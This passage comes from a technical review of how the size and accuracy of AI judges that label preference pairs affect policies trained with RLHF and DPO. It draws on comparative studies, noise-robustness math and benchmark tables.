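| OPT-2.7B | 58.5% | 55.1% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 62.8% | 56.1% | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| OPT-13B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 53.5% | 57.0% |
| Average | 61.2% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 55.2% |

On conversations, the judge's labels and human labels again work about equally well, and which is better varies by policy. On summaries, human labels produce better policies at all four sizes, and policies trained on the judge's labels do no better on average than the models they started from. For the 13-billion-parameter policy, human labels also produce better summaries under two alternatives to DPO, and when GPT-4 is the evaluator.

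These are single runs, and scores typically varied by two to four points between thirds of the test set, so no single row is strong evidence. The consistent direction on summaries is better evidence, even though one judge labeled the pairs for all four policies. It contradicts Tao and Li's summarization result, and the scoring method can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same DeBERTa reward model for this task. The smaller share of human labels for the judge or the longer training may explain it. Another possible reason is that the scores count only improvement over the supervised starting point. These policies had already learned to imitate the responses the judge picked by that point, so the scores leave out any benefit from that stage.

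The deficit on summaries disappeared when Afzali and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer judge with four times as many parameters. Qwen2.5 policies averaged 58.7 percent with its labels and 58.1 percent with human labels. The policies changed along with the judge, so this does not show that 125 million parameters are too few for the task. When the smaller judge, OPT-125M, labeled conversations for the more modern Qwen2.5-14B, the policy scored 77.7 percent, compared with 78.8 percent with human labels.

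In their replication, Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M in Tao and Li's way and found that it agreed with people on just 52.1 percent of the conversation pairs, barely above chance. If labels that poor can work as well as human ones, the comparison may be insensitive to label quality. But the 52.1 percent figure is uncertain, because Afzali and colleagues describe this test as comparing the raw probabilities of the two responses, which favors shorter ones, while elsewhere they give the correct formula, which includes the reference model. Tao and Li's setup, at least, was sensitive to bad labels. When they made 39.4 percent of the human labels wrong at random, the policy's gold reward fell from 4.63 to 3.91.

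### The disagreement with Burns and colleagues

A year before Tao and Li, researchers at OpenAI had reached a much less favorable conclusion about weak judges. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that problem, they had small models supervise large ones. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model, the student, on the result. They then measured how much of the distance between the small model and the student's full ability the student had covered:

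$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

When the task was to predict human preferences between ChatGPT responses, students trained on a weak model's labels usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and that of a student trained on correct labels. If those accuracies were 60 and 70 percent, for example, a student that recovered 10 percent of the gap would be right 61 percent of the time. The share recovered was almost never above 20 percent, even when the two models were fairly close in size. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may scale poorly to models beyond human ability unless researchers improve the method.

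Tao and Li reply that Burns and colleagues measured the wrong thing. Burns and colleagues trained reward models and measured their accuracy, but did not use them to train a policy. Tao and Li argue that agreement with noisy human labels is a questionable measure, and that the trained policy's responses matter instead. They found no loss in the quality of those responses.

The two results are compatible. A student can be much less accurate than it would have been with human labels, while a policy trained on equally imperfect labels still writes good responses. But the difference in measures cannot fully explain the results, because Le and colleagues measured accuracy, as Burns and colleagues did, and still found no loss on Anthropic's data. They used judges of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to label pairs for 8-billion-parameter reward models and averaged over three runs.

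| Judge and student | Dataset | Judge | Student, judge's labels | Student, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B and 8B | Anthropic, helpful | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Llama, 1B and 8B | Anthropic, harmless | 70.0% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| Llama, 1B and 8B | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | Anthropic, helpful | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | Anthropic, harmless | 71.8% | 73.3% | 72.7% |
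| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% |

The judge's labels were as good as human ones on both parts of the Anthropic data, the source of Tao and Li's conversations, but clearly worse on HelpSteer3. There, the Llama student recovered about a third of the gap, and the Qwen3 student ended up less accurate than its judge. Whether a study finds a gap can therefore depend on the dataset. Any gap on the Anthropic data would be small, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on human labels beats a judge a fraction of its size by at most three points.

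Cleaner human labels would explain why a judge's weakness shows on HelpSteer3, but that dataset also has far fewer pairs, with about 8,900 to train the judge compared with 57,700 for the helpful data. The number of pairs alone does not explain the difference, because the judge's labels held up on another safety dataset with 13,400. Burns and colleagues used a proprietary dataset from the training of ChatGPT's reward models, so outsiders cannot check which of these public datasets it resembles.

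Brief training may also have helped Tao and Li. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the data, as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping each student when its accuracy peaked, which requires the correct labels, recovered only about five percentage points more of the gap, so overfitting explains a small part of their unfavorable result.

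A student trained on a judge's labels can match one trained on human labels on familiar data but do worse on other data. Le and colleagues also tested each student on datasets it had not trained on. The Llama student trained on a judge's HelpSteer3 labels matched 54.4 percent of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, compared with 61.0 percent for the one trained on human labels. That difference was unusually large. On average, students trained on a judge's labels scored 6.4 points lower than models trained on human labels from the new dataset itself, while students trained on human labels from the original dataset scored 5.2 points lower.

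## Do labels from much larger judges train better policies?

In the experiment that comes closest to changing only the judge's size, a much larger judge led to a policy that was slightly better at most. Lee and colleagues labeled the same pairs of Reddit summaries with PaLM 2 L and with PaLM 2 XS, then used each set of labels to train an XS reward model and then an XS policy. Human raters preferred the trained policy to the supervised model it started from 71 percent of the time when the labels came from L, and 68 percent when they came from XS.

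If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.07). That corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the true advantage of the large judge's labels could plausibly be anywhere from zero to six points. The win rates come from comparing each policy with the starting model, not with the other policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they imply that the policy trained on L's labels would win about 53.5 percent of direct comparisons with the other.

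A third policy, trained on human labels, extends the comparison.

| Source of labels | Agreement with annotators | Accuracy of the reward model | Win rate over starting point | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Human annotators | | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

The gap between the two judges shrinks from 15 points in agreement to 8 in reward model accuracy and 3 in win rate, and it disappears when win rate is corrected for length. Human labels produced the most accurate reward model by 5 points, yet raters split evenly between the policy trained on human labels and the one trained on L's labels.

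### The reward model in between

The policies learned from the judges only through reward models, which were all the same small size. The XS judge's reward model matched human preferences more often than the judge did, while the L judge's reward model matched them less often than its judge did. Because a reward model scores each summary separately, it cannot pick up the XS judge's position bias. It may also be too small to learn everything a large judge's labels contain.

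The two accuracy columns come from different test pairs, because Lee and colleagues tested the judges on high-confidence pairs and the reward models on a separate held-out set. Harder test pairs would narrow the gap by pulling every figure toward 50 percent. But a change in difficulty would move both figures in the same direction, and here one rose and the other fell, so some of the narrowing is probably real.

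The small reward model and policy may have limited the benefit of L's labels, so the result may not hold for a larger policy. Labels still made a difference in this setup, since L's more elaborate prompt led to a significantly better policy with agreement only 1.9 points higher. It is odd that two points of agreement from a better prompt mattered when fifteen from a larger model barely did. Chance may be part of the reason, and Lee and colleagues caution that comparing two policies is not enough to determine how much label accuracy matters.

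### The correction for length

To estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two summaries, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. The corrected win rate is the predicted rate at a length ratio of 1, or $\sigma(a+b)$. Summaries from the policy trained on L's labels averaged 164 characters and those from the starting point 132, a ratio of about 1.24. A drop from 71 to 59 percent then implies a $b$ of about 2.2, so a summary 10 percent longer than an otherwise equal one gains about five percentage points.

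The correction took 12 points from the policy trained on L's labels and 9 from the one trained on XS's, leaving both at 59 percent. The large judge's small advantage may therefore have come entirely from length. But longer summaries can also be better because they cover more of a post's important points, so the correction may have removed a real benefit of L's labels along with the effect of padding. The corrected figures are also estimates, so the tie does not rule out a small difference. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect and suggest that it would be better to train all the policies to write summaries of similar length.

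### Four judges for one small policy

Tao and Li compared OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 as judges on the Anthropic conversations. Each judge labeled the same pairs for an OPT-1.3B policy. The policies trained on labels from the first three judges earned nearly the same gold reward, even though Llama-3-8B has 64 times as many parameters as OPT-125M. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels scored below the one trained on OPT-125M's labels.

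The GPT-4 result is weak evidence about the effect of judge size, because Tao and Li fine-tuned the other three judges on these annotators' labels but only prompted GPT-4, using instructions adapted from Lee and colleagues. The agreement results above suggest that a small model without this fine-tuning would probably have done much worse.

GPT-4 also gave inconsistent answers on many of these pairs. Tao and Li asked it ten times which of two responses was better and recorded the share of answers that agreed with the majority. That share averaged 84 percent on pairs where OPT-125M had matched the human label and 66 percent on pairs where it had not. Choosing at random would average 62 percent. Much of the difference between judges' labels may therefore come from pairs on which even GPT-4 does not answer consistently.

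The near-tie among the fine-tuned judges is better evidence about the effect of judge size, but it comes from one small policy. A 1.3-billion-parameter model may be unable to use the finer distinctions in a better judge's labels. Scores in this setup also seem to vary by a few tenths of a point from run to run, so only fairly large differences between judges would stand out.

### A better labeler for a stronger policy

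Changing the judge made a clearer difference in *SimPO* (2024), which introduces a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that its developer had already trained extensively. It wrote five responses to each prompt, and a judge scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a training pair, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The first version of the experiment used PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters, and a later version used ArmoRM, which has 8 billion.

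Two benchmarks measured the results, both with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator. AlpacaEval 2 compares a policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 instructions and adjusts for answer length. Arena-Hard compares a policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 on 500 mostly technical questions.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM |
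|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.0% | 26.0% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 30.5% | 36.6% |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

With DPO, training on PairRM's labels added 14 points on AlpacaEval 2 and training on ArmoRM's added 22, so the better judge increased the benefit of training by more than half. All nine methods in the experiment scored higher on both benchmarks with ArmoRM's labels than with PairRM's, by an average of about 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3 on Arena-Hard. These nine results are not independent, because the methods share the same labels and test prompts, but sampling error in the prompts alone cannot explain the 8-point difference with DPO.

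The gain still cannot be attributed to size, because PairRM compares two responses directly while ArmoRM scores each one, and the two judges were trained on different data. The SimPO runs with different judges also differed in two training settings, so the DPO figures are a better guide to the judge's effect.

Part of the reason why the judge mattered more here may be that it chose the pairs as well as labeling them. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues and of Tao and Li, both responses were fixed and the judge decided only which one won. When a judge picks the best and worst of five, a weak judge also picks pairs that differ less in quality. Suppose the quality of the responses follows a normal distribution, and the judge's scores have a correlation $\rho$ with true quality. The expected difference in quality between the chosen winner and loser is then

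$$2.33\,\rho$$

standard deviations, where 2.33 is the expected range of five draws from a normal distribution. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 would produce an average gap of 1.9 standard deviations, and one with 0.5 would produce 1.2.

Training on the better labels still made the model worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the starting model scored 68.7 percent. After DPO, it scored 49.8 percent with PairRM's labels and 54.5 percent with ArmoRM's. Lower learning rates preserved more of the model's mathematical ability but reduced its chat scores somewhat, which suggests that the loss came largely from how aggressively the model was trained.

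One result from human voters suggests that the chat gains reflect more than GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. A Gemma-2-9B model trained with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare anonymous models. There was no counterpart trained on PairRM's labels, so the result confirms that the larger judge's labels can help, but not that they help more than PairRM's.

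### Large judges and the questions they answer

Among judges that are all fairly strong, the choice of judge seems to matter less. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, describes a test in which five prompted judges labeled responses to the same 10,000 prompts for DPO. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The resulting policies performed similarly, though the one trained on GPT-4o's labels did slightly better. The two Llama judges come from the same family, so their similar results suggest that nearly six times as many parameters made little difference at that scale.

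A large judge can also do worse than a small one. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on labels from three judges. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and for each judge they kept the 40 percent of pairs whose scores differed most. Two of the judges were reward models, ArmoRM and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork. The third was a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which they used in three ways.

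| Source of labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | InFoBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3% | 36.2% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 50.8% | 38.1% | 83.5% | 70.2% |
| Skywork, 27B | 55.1% | 41.5% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B, one overall score | 51.0% | 33.4% | 76.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B, four separate qualities | 52.8% | 38.7% | 80.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B, checklist | 54.6% | 37.1% | 84.1% | 72.6% |

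The AlpacaEval 2 figures are again adjusted for length. InFoBench measures how many of a prompt's requirements a response meets. The IFEval column gives the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit.

When it gave each response one overall score, the largest judge produced the worst results on AlpacaEval 2 and InFoBench, and the policy ended up no better on any benchmark than before training. The checklist version used the same 72-billion-parameter model but broke each prompt into yes-or-no requirements, which the model scored separately. Where possible, a program also checked the response. This raised the policy's InFoBench score by 8 points over the single-score version, and its scores on the other three benchmarks by almost 4. The way the judge was used therefore had a large effect with its size held constant, although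 the programs contributed some of the gain.

An example suggests what went wrong with the single score. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string with words from several languages. Identical scores like these provide no preference to train on. When the judge was asked whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct answer 95 and the garbled one 0.

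The results from the two reward models are mixed on whether size helps. Policies trained on Skywork's labels scored higher than those trained on ArmoRM's by about 4 points on Arena-Hard and 3 on AlpacaEval 2, but slightly lower on InFoBench and IFEval. The two reward models also differ in their training data and base models.

A developer with access to a strong model could skip judging and train the policy to imitate that model's answers. Viswanathan and colleagues tried this with the same 72-billion-parameter model. The policy's score fell from 51.3 to 32.6 percent on Arena-Hard and from 78.1 to 73.5 percent on InFoBench. In this case the large model was more useful as a judge than as a source of examples, at least when it judged with a checklist. But the policy's developer had already trained it to follow instructions, and imitating new answers may have undone part of that training. A model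 that had not yet learned to follow instructions might gain more from good examples.

### Small judges that learn from large ones

By 2026, policies trained with a well-trained small judge could score as well on chat benchmarks as those trained with a judge several times larger. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two judges from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge first lists the concrete differences between two responses and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the responses on each criterion, and weighs the results to reach a verdict.

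Chen and colleagues used each judge to label pairs for DPO, with the same policy and training settings as Viswanathan and colleagues.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 55.1% | 44.8% | 41.5% | 47.1% |
| RubricRM, 8B | 52.9% | 47.0% | 41.3% | 47.1% |
| RightDiff, 4B | 53.8% | 45.8% | 41.6% | 47.1% |
| RightDiff, 8B | 56.4% | 47.1% | 42.5% | 48.7% |

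The 4-billion-parameter judge matched the 27-billion-parameter one on average, scoring slightly lower on Arena-Hard and slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2. Differences of about a point are within sampling error on these benchmarks, and the average counts AlpacaEval 2 twice. The scores for Skywork are identical to those published by Viswanathan and colleagues, so Chen and colleagues probably did not rerun that training. If so, small differences in setup could have either produced a gap in scores or hidden one.

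The two RightDiff judges offer a cleaner test of size because they share a model family, training data and method. Doubling the judge's parameter count raised the policy's score by 2.6 points on Arena-Hard and by about 1 point on both AlpacaEval 2 measures. The policy improved on all three measures, but each gain is small enough to be due to chance. The larger judge was also more accurate, averaging 81.1 percent on two judging benchmarks, compared with 79.5 percent for the smaller one.

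These small judges still depended on a large model. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, write a structured evaluation of each training pair, and kept only the evaluations whose verdict matched the pair's existing label. The small judges first learned to imitate 50,000 of these evaluations, then trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult pairs. They earned a reward only for a correct verdict, and the reward was larger the more closely the differences they described between the two responses matched those in the large model's evaluation. The results show that a small judge can do the labeling once a large model has helped to train it.

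RightDiff's advantage over a prompted judge is less informative than it appears. Chen and colleagues report an average of only 37.7 percent for a policy trained on labels from a prompted judge, which they describe as GPT-4o. But the scores match, to the decimal, those that Viswanathan and colleagues reported when the judge was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 giving a single overall score. The comparison therefore shows that RightDiff's labels were better than those of a large model used badly, not that they were better than GPT-4o's. Chen and colleagues did list GPT-4o separately for accuracy, and it scored 79.6 percent, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter RightDiff judge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result doesn't show that RightDiff matches a current frontier model.

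*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares newer judges, but only on their labels. It measures how well eight prompted frontier models, including GPT-5.4, and a Qwen3 judge with 8 billion parameters predict people's preferences about advertising in model responses, with a tie as a third possible answer. Before training on human comparisons, the small judge was right 40.3 percent of the time in one condition and 36.5 percent in the other. Training raised these figures to 50.5 and 55.8 percent, which were 2.4 and 5.4 points above the best frontier model. Tao and Li found the same pattern with GPT-4, where training on the task made up for a very large difference in size. It is uncertain how much a policy would gain from the extra accuracy, since a 15-point gap between judges left the policies almost equal in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

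## Why can a less accurate judge train almost as good a policy?

Random mistakes by a judge weaken the training signal but do not reverse it, so a policy can still learn the right preferences from enough pairs. Policies also gain less from each additional pair, so losing a moderate amount of signal does little harm. Together these effects could explain much of why a 15-point gap in agreement between two PaLM 2 judges shrank to a 3-point gap in win rate. Labels from Tao and Li's small judge trained a much better policy than labels with random mistakes at the same rate. Many of the judge's apparent mistakes were probably corrections of the annotators' errors, and others were on pairs whose responses were about equally good.

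### How random errors weaken the signal

Let $p$ be the probability that an accurate label would favor response A over response B, and suppose the judge flips each label with probability $e$, which is below one half. The judge's label favors A if an accurate label would favor A and the judge leaves it alone, or if an accurate label would favor B and the judge flips it. The observed preference for A is therefore

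$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half gives the size of A's lead:

$$(1-2e)\,p + e - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Because $1-2e$ is positive, the response preferred in most accurate labels is also preferred in most of the judge's labels, but by a smaller margin. If A is preferred in 80 percent of accurate labels, a judge with $e = 0.3$ prefers it 62 percent of the time.

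It takes more labels to detect a smaller lead. The sampling error of an average over $n$ labels is roughly $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ when preferences are not too lopsided, so the lead grows relative to the error in proportion to $(1-2e)\sqrt{n}$. To keep that ratio constant, the number of pairs must grow roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

A training set rarely contains many labels for the same pair, but the reasoning also applies to labels on different pairs. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey for statisticians, fitting a simple reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between responses. Every pair helps estimate the same parameters, so correct labels on some pairs can outweigh wrong labels on similar ones.

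If we assume for now that the human labels are correct, a judge's error rate $e$ is how often it disagrees with them. PaLM 2 XS agreed with the labels 62.7 percent of the time, so its $1-2e$ is 0.254. PaLM 2 L agreed 78.0 percent of the time, so its $1-2e$ is 0.56. The smaller judge therefore needs $(0.56/0.254)^2 \approx 4.9$ times as many pairs as the larger one.

The human labels contain errors too. With $h$ for the annotators' accuracy, $a$ for the judge's, and independent errors, the earlier formula for noisy human labels becomes

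$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2h-1)(2a-1)$$

As before, $h$ is about 0.85 if two annotators agree 75 percent of the time. Dividing out the annotators' factor of 0.71 gives an estimate of the judges' accuracy.

| Source of labels | Agreement with an annotator | Estimated accuracy | Pairs needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 68% | 7.8 times |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 90% | 1.6 times |
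| One annotator | 75% | 85% | 2.0 times |

The ratio between the two judges is still 4.9, because the annotators' factor cancels out. The judges' estimated accuracies are probably somewhat too high, since annotators are likely to agree more than 75 percent of the time on the high-confidence test pairs. A label from PaLM 2 L may therefore be worth only about as much as one from an annotator.

These calculations assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong and that errors on different pairs are independent. The error rate can, however, depend on whether the better response comes first or second. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that one-sided errors have the same effect on reward modeling as symmetric errors at the same average rate. In their example, the better response comes first in 80 percent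 of pairs. The judge labels all of those correctly but gets half of the others wrong, which is equivalent to flipping 10 percent of all labels at random. The equivalence holds because swapping the two responses in a pair makes no difference to the reward model. It does not cover a bias toward something in the text, such as length, because the reward model can learn that bias.

Nishimori and colleagues also show that a reward can be useful even if its values are inaccurate. If it ranks every pair of responses in the right order, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is better than the reference model, though the size of the improvement isn't guaranteed.

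### Noise in DPO

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor for a simplified policy. Their bound on the policy's shortfall from the best possible one grows as $1/(1-2e)$, so the number of pairs needed to guarantee a given quality grows as its square. The guarantee applies to a modified loss, robust DPO, which requires an estimate of the flip rate:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

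Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the label as given, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. The reversed terms cancel in the average over random flips, leaving the ordinary loss on clean labels.

Ordinary DPO has no such correction, so the reward differences it learns between responses are too small. For close pairs, they are about $1-2e$ times the true differences. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so this has about the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $1-2e$. With labels from PaLM 2 XS, the policy would move as if the penalty for moving away from the reference model were nearly three times as large. Some of the damage from a noisy judge therefore comes from weaker training.

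Chowdhury and colleagues tested their robust DPO loss on a simple task, completing movie reviews so that they sound positive. They had 10,000 training pairs with clear differences and flipped 40 percent of the labels. A sentiment classifier scored ordinary DPO at 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with noisy ones. Robust DPO scored 0.99 on the same noisy pairs. By the formula above, 10,000 pairs at this flip rate are worth only about 400 clean ones, which was apparently enough for this task.

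How much label noise a policy can tolerate also depends on how distinct the preferred and rejected examples are, as Im and Li (2025) analyze in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* If the two kinds of example lie far apart in the model's internal representation, accuracy can stay high until close to half the labels are flipped. If they lie close together, accuracy falls sooner and the policy needs more pairs. In experiments with Llama models, a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated less noise than an 8-billion one, and an instruction-tuned version of the larger model tolerated the most. The same noisy labels may therefore harm a small policy more than a large one, although these experiments measured how accurately the models classified new examples, not the quality of their responses.

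### Diminishing returns from more pairs

Needing 4.9 times as many pairs sounds like a serious handicap, but policy quality rises very slowly with the number of pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models training as a search for the best of many responses whose quality follows a normal distribution. With $M$ labeled pairs and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence from the reference model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

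$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The logarithm appears because the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations, so searching through many more responses helps only a little. If $K$ is the smaller term, the policy cannot move far enough to use all the information in the labels, and extra pairs do not improve it.

Suppose each judge labels 100,000 pairs. The less accurate judge's labels are then worth about 20,600 of the better judge's, and the ratio of the two gains is

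$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 20{,}600}{\log 100{,}000}} \approx 0.93$$

The policy loses about 7 percent of the gain. The loss is larger when few of the pairs are relevant to a given prompt, and comes to 12 percent if only 1 percent are. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the win rate was 21 points above 50 percent with the large judge's labels and 18 points above with the small judge's, a loss of 14 percent of the gain. The comparison is rough because win rates and reward scores are on different scales and the 3-point gap could be due to chance.

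The square-root formula closely fit the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It also held when the labels were noisy. However, in the version of the theory that covers noisy labels, errors are most likely when two responses are close in quality, so the calculation above combines two somewhat different models of error.

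Experiments that vary the noise directly show a similar pattern, with small losses at low noise rates and large ones near 50 percent. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter policy on summaries and conversations. An 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the correct labels and graded the trained policies. Before training, they corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of the labels. Below 30 percent noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate over the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy at 45 percent noise but made it worse at 50 percent.

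The estimated error rates of the PaLM 2 judges, 10 and 32 percent, lie mostly in the flatter part of this range. Gao and colleagues' results are still consistent with a gap in win rate much larger than 3 points.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found much the same for reward models trained on graded preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels randomized, 75.7 percent with half, and 72.2 percent with three quarters. It fell close to chance, at 53.2 percent, only when all the labels were random.

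### Errors that are not random

Tao and Li tested whether their small judge's mistakes had the same effect as random ones. The judge, OPT-125M, matched the human labels on 60.6 percent of pairs, so they reversed a random 39.4 percent of the human labels to make a second set with the same match rate. They then trained OPT-1.3B on each full set, on only the labels that matched the human ones, and on only the labels that didn't. The table gives the policies' gold rewards.

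| Pairs used | Small judge's labels | Randomly flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that match the annotators' | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels that contradict the annotators' | 4.01 | 1.53 |

The untrained model scored about 2.2, and training on the original human labels raised the score to 4.63. Adding the random contradictions to the matching labels lowered the score by 0.66, but adding the judge's contradictions did not lower it. Training only on random contradictions made the model worse than the untrained model.

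In the two full sets, the judge's labels and the randomly flipped labels match the human labels equally often, but the judge's are probably much more accurate. Im and Li cite estimates that 25 to 30 percent of this dataset's human labels are wrong. At 25 percent, the annotators' factor (twice their accuracy, minus one) is 0.5. A match rate of 60.6 percent corresponds to a factor of 0.212. Random flips add new errors to the annotators' own, so the factors multiply to about 0.11, an accuracy of 55 percent. The judge never saw the human labels, so the annotators' errors lower its match rate without making its own labels worse. If its errors are independent of theirs, its factor is $0.212/0.5 \approx 0.42$, an accuracy of 71 percent. The flipped labels would then need about 16 times as many pairs to carry the same signal.

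The same assumptions explain the results for the contradictions. They imply that the judge is right in about 45 percent of its disagreements with annotators, so those labels carry almost no signal in either direction. A randomly flipped label would be right only when the annotator was wrong, which is 25 percent of the time, so flipped labels train the policy toward the wrong preferences. Tao and Li found that their gold model preferred the judge's choice in 44.3 percent of disagreements, and GPT-4 preferred it in 46 percent. The match with the estimate is partly luck, because an annotator error rate of 30 percent would predict 58 percent. Independence is also doubtful, since the judge was trained on other labels by the same annotators and could have picked up any biases they share.

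The labels had almost no signal, so they cannot explain why the policy improved from 2.2 to 4.01. Much of that gain probably came from the imitation stage before DPO, in which the policy learns from the chosen responses alone. Even in the disputed pairs, the responses the judge chose had an average gold reward of 5.17. When Tao and Li skipped the imitation stage in the main experiment, the policy's score fell from 4.84 to 3.83. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also describes an experiment in which worse responses in the imitation stage led to a worse policy after DPO, even though the preference pairs were the same.

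### Mistakes on close pairs

The judge's mistakes also did less harm because many were on pairs of responses that were similar in quality. When the judge and the annotators agreed, the winner's gold reward was 2.27 higher than the loser's on average. When they disagreed, the annotators' choice was only 0.36 higher. Across all pairs, the winner's average advantage was 1.52 with human labels and 1.23 with the judge's, or about 80 percent as large. If the same share of human labels had been flipped at random, the advantage would have been only $0.212 \times 1.52 \approx 0.32$. GPT-4 was also less consistent on the pairs where the judge and the annotators disagreed, which suggests that those pairs were harder to separate.

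A result from Gao and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Besides random flips, they tested two kinds of noise that cause more mistakes on close pairs. In one, the probability of the correct label depended on the difference in gold reward. In the other, they added random errors to each response's reward before comparing the responses. At the same error rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same harm.

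The difference may lie in how the two studies measured errors. Gao and colleagues counted errors against the same gold model that graded the policies, so label sets with equal error rates were equally accurate by that model's standard. Tao and Li matched their two sets on agreement with noisy human labels, which probably left the judge's labels far more accurate than the other set. If so, the judge succeeded more because it averaged out annotators' errors than because of where its own errors fell. Gao and colleagues could still have missed small differences between the kinds of noise.

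### A preference shared by the judge and the evaluator

The judge's labels might also look good because the judge and the gold evaluator share a bias. A shared bias toward longer responses is plausible, because much of the policies' lead disappeared when Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of explanation is incomplete. When the judge and the annotators disagreed, the gold model agreed with the annotators in most cases, so it was not just repeating the judge's preferences. Tao and Li also measured how similar each model's responses were to the ones annotators had chosen. Across prompts, the similarity scores of the policy trained on the judge's labels tracked those of the policy trained on human labels ($R^2 = 0.58$) more closely than those of the judge ($R^2 = 0.49$). But the two policies were the same size and the judge was much smaller, which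 alone could explain the difference. Comparing responses of equal length would be a better test.

Unlike random errors, a bias toward length does not average out over more pairs, and it can make a judge rank a long bad answer above a short good one. Some systematic errors do less harm because they leave the ranking unchanged. A judge that exaggerates every difference between responses, for example, still ranks them in the right order. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, accuracy barely changed when the grades were consistently miscalibrated.

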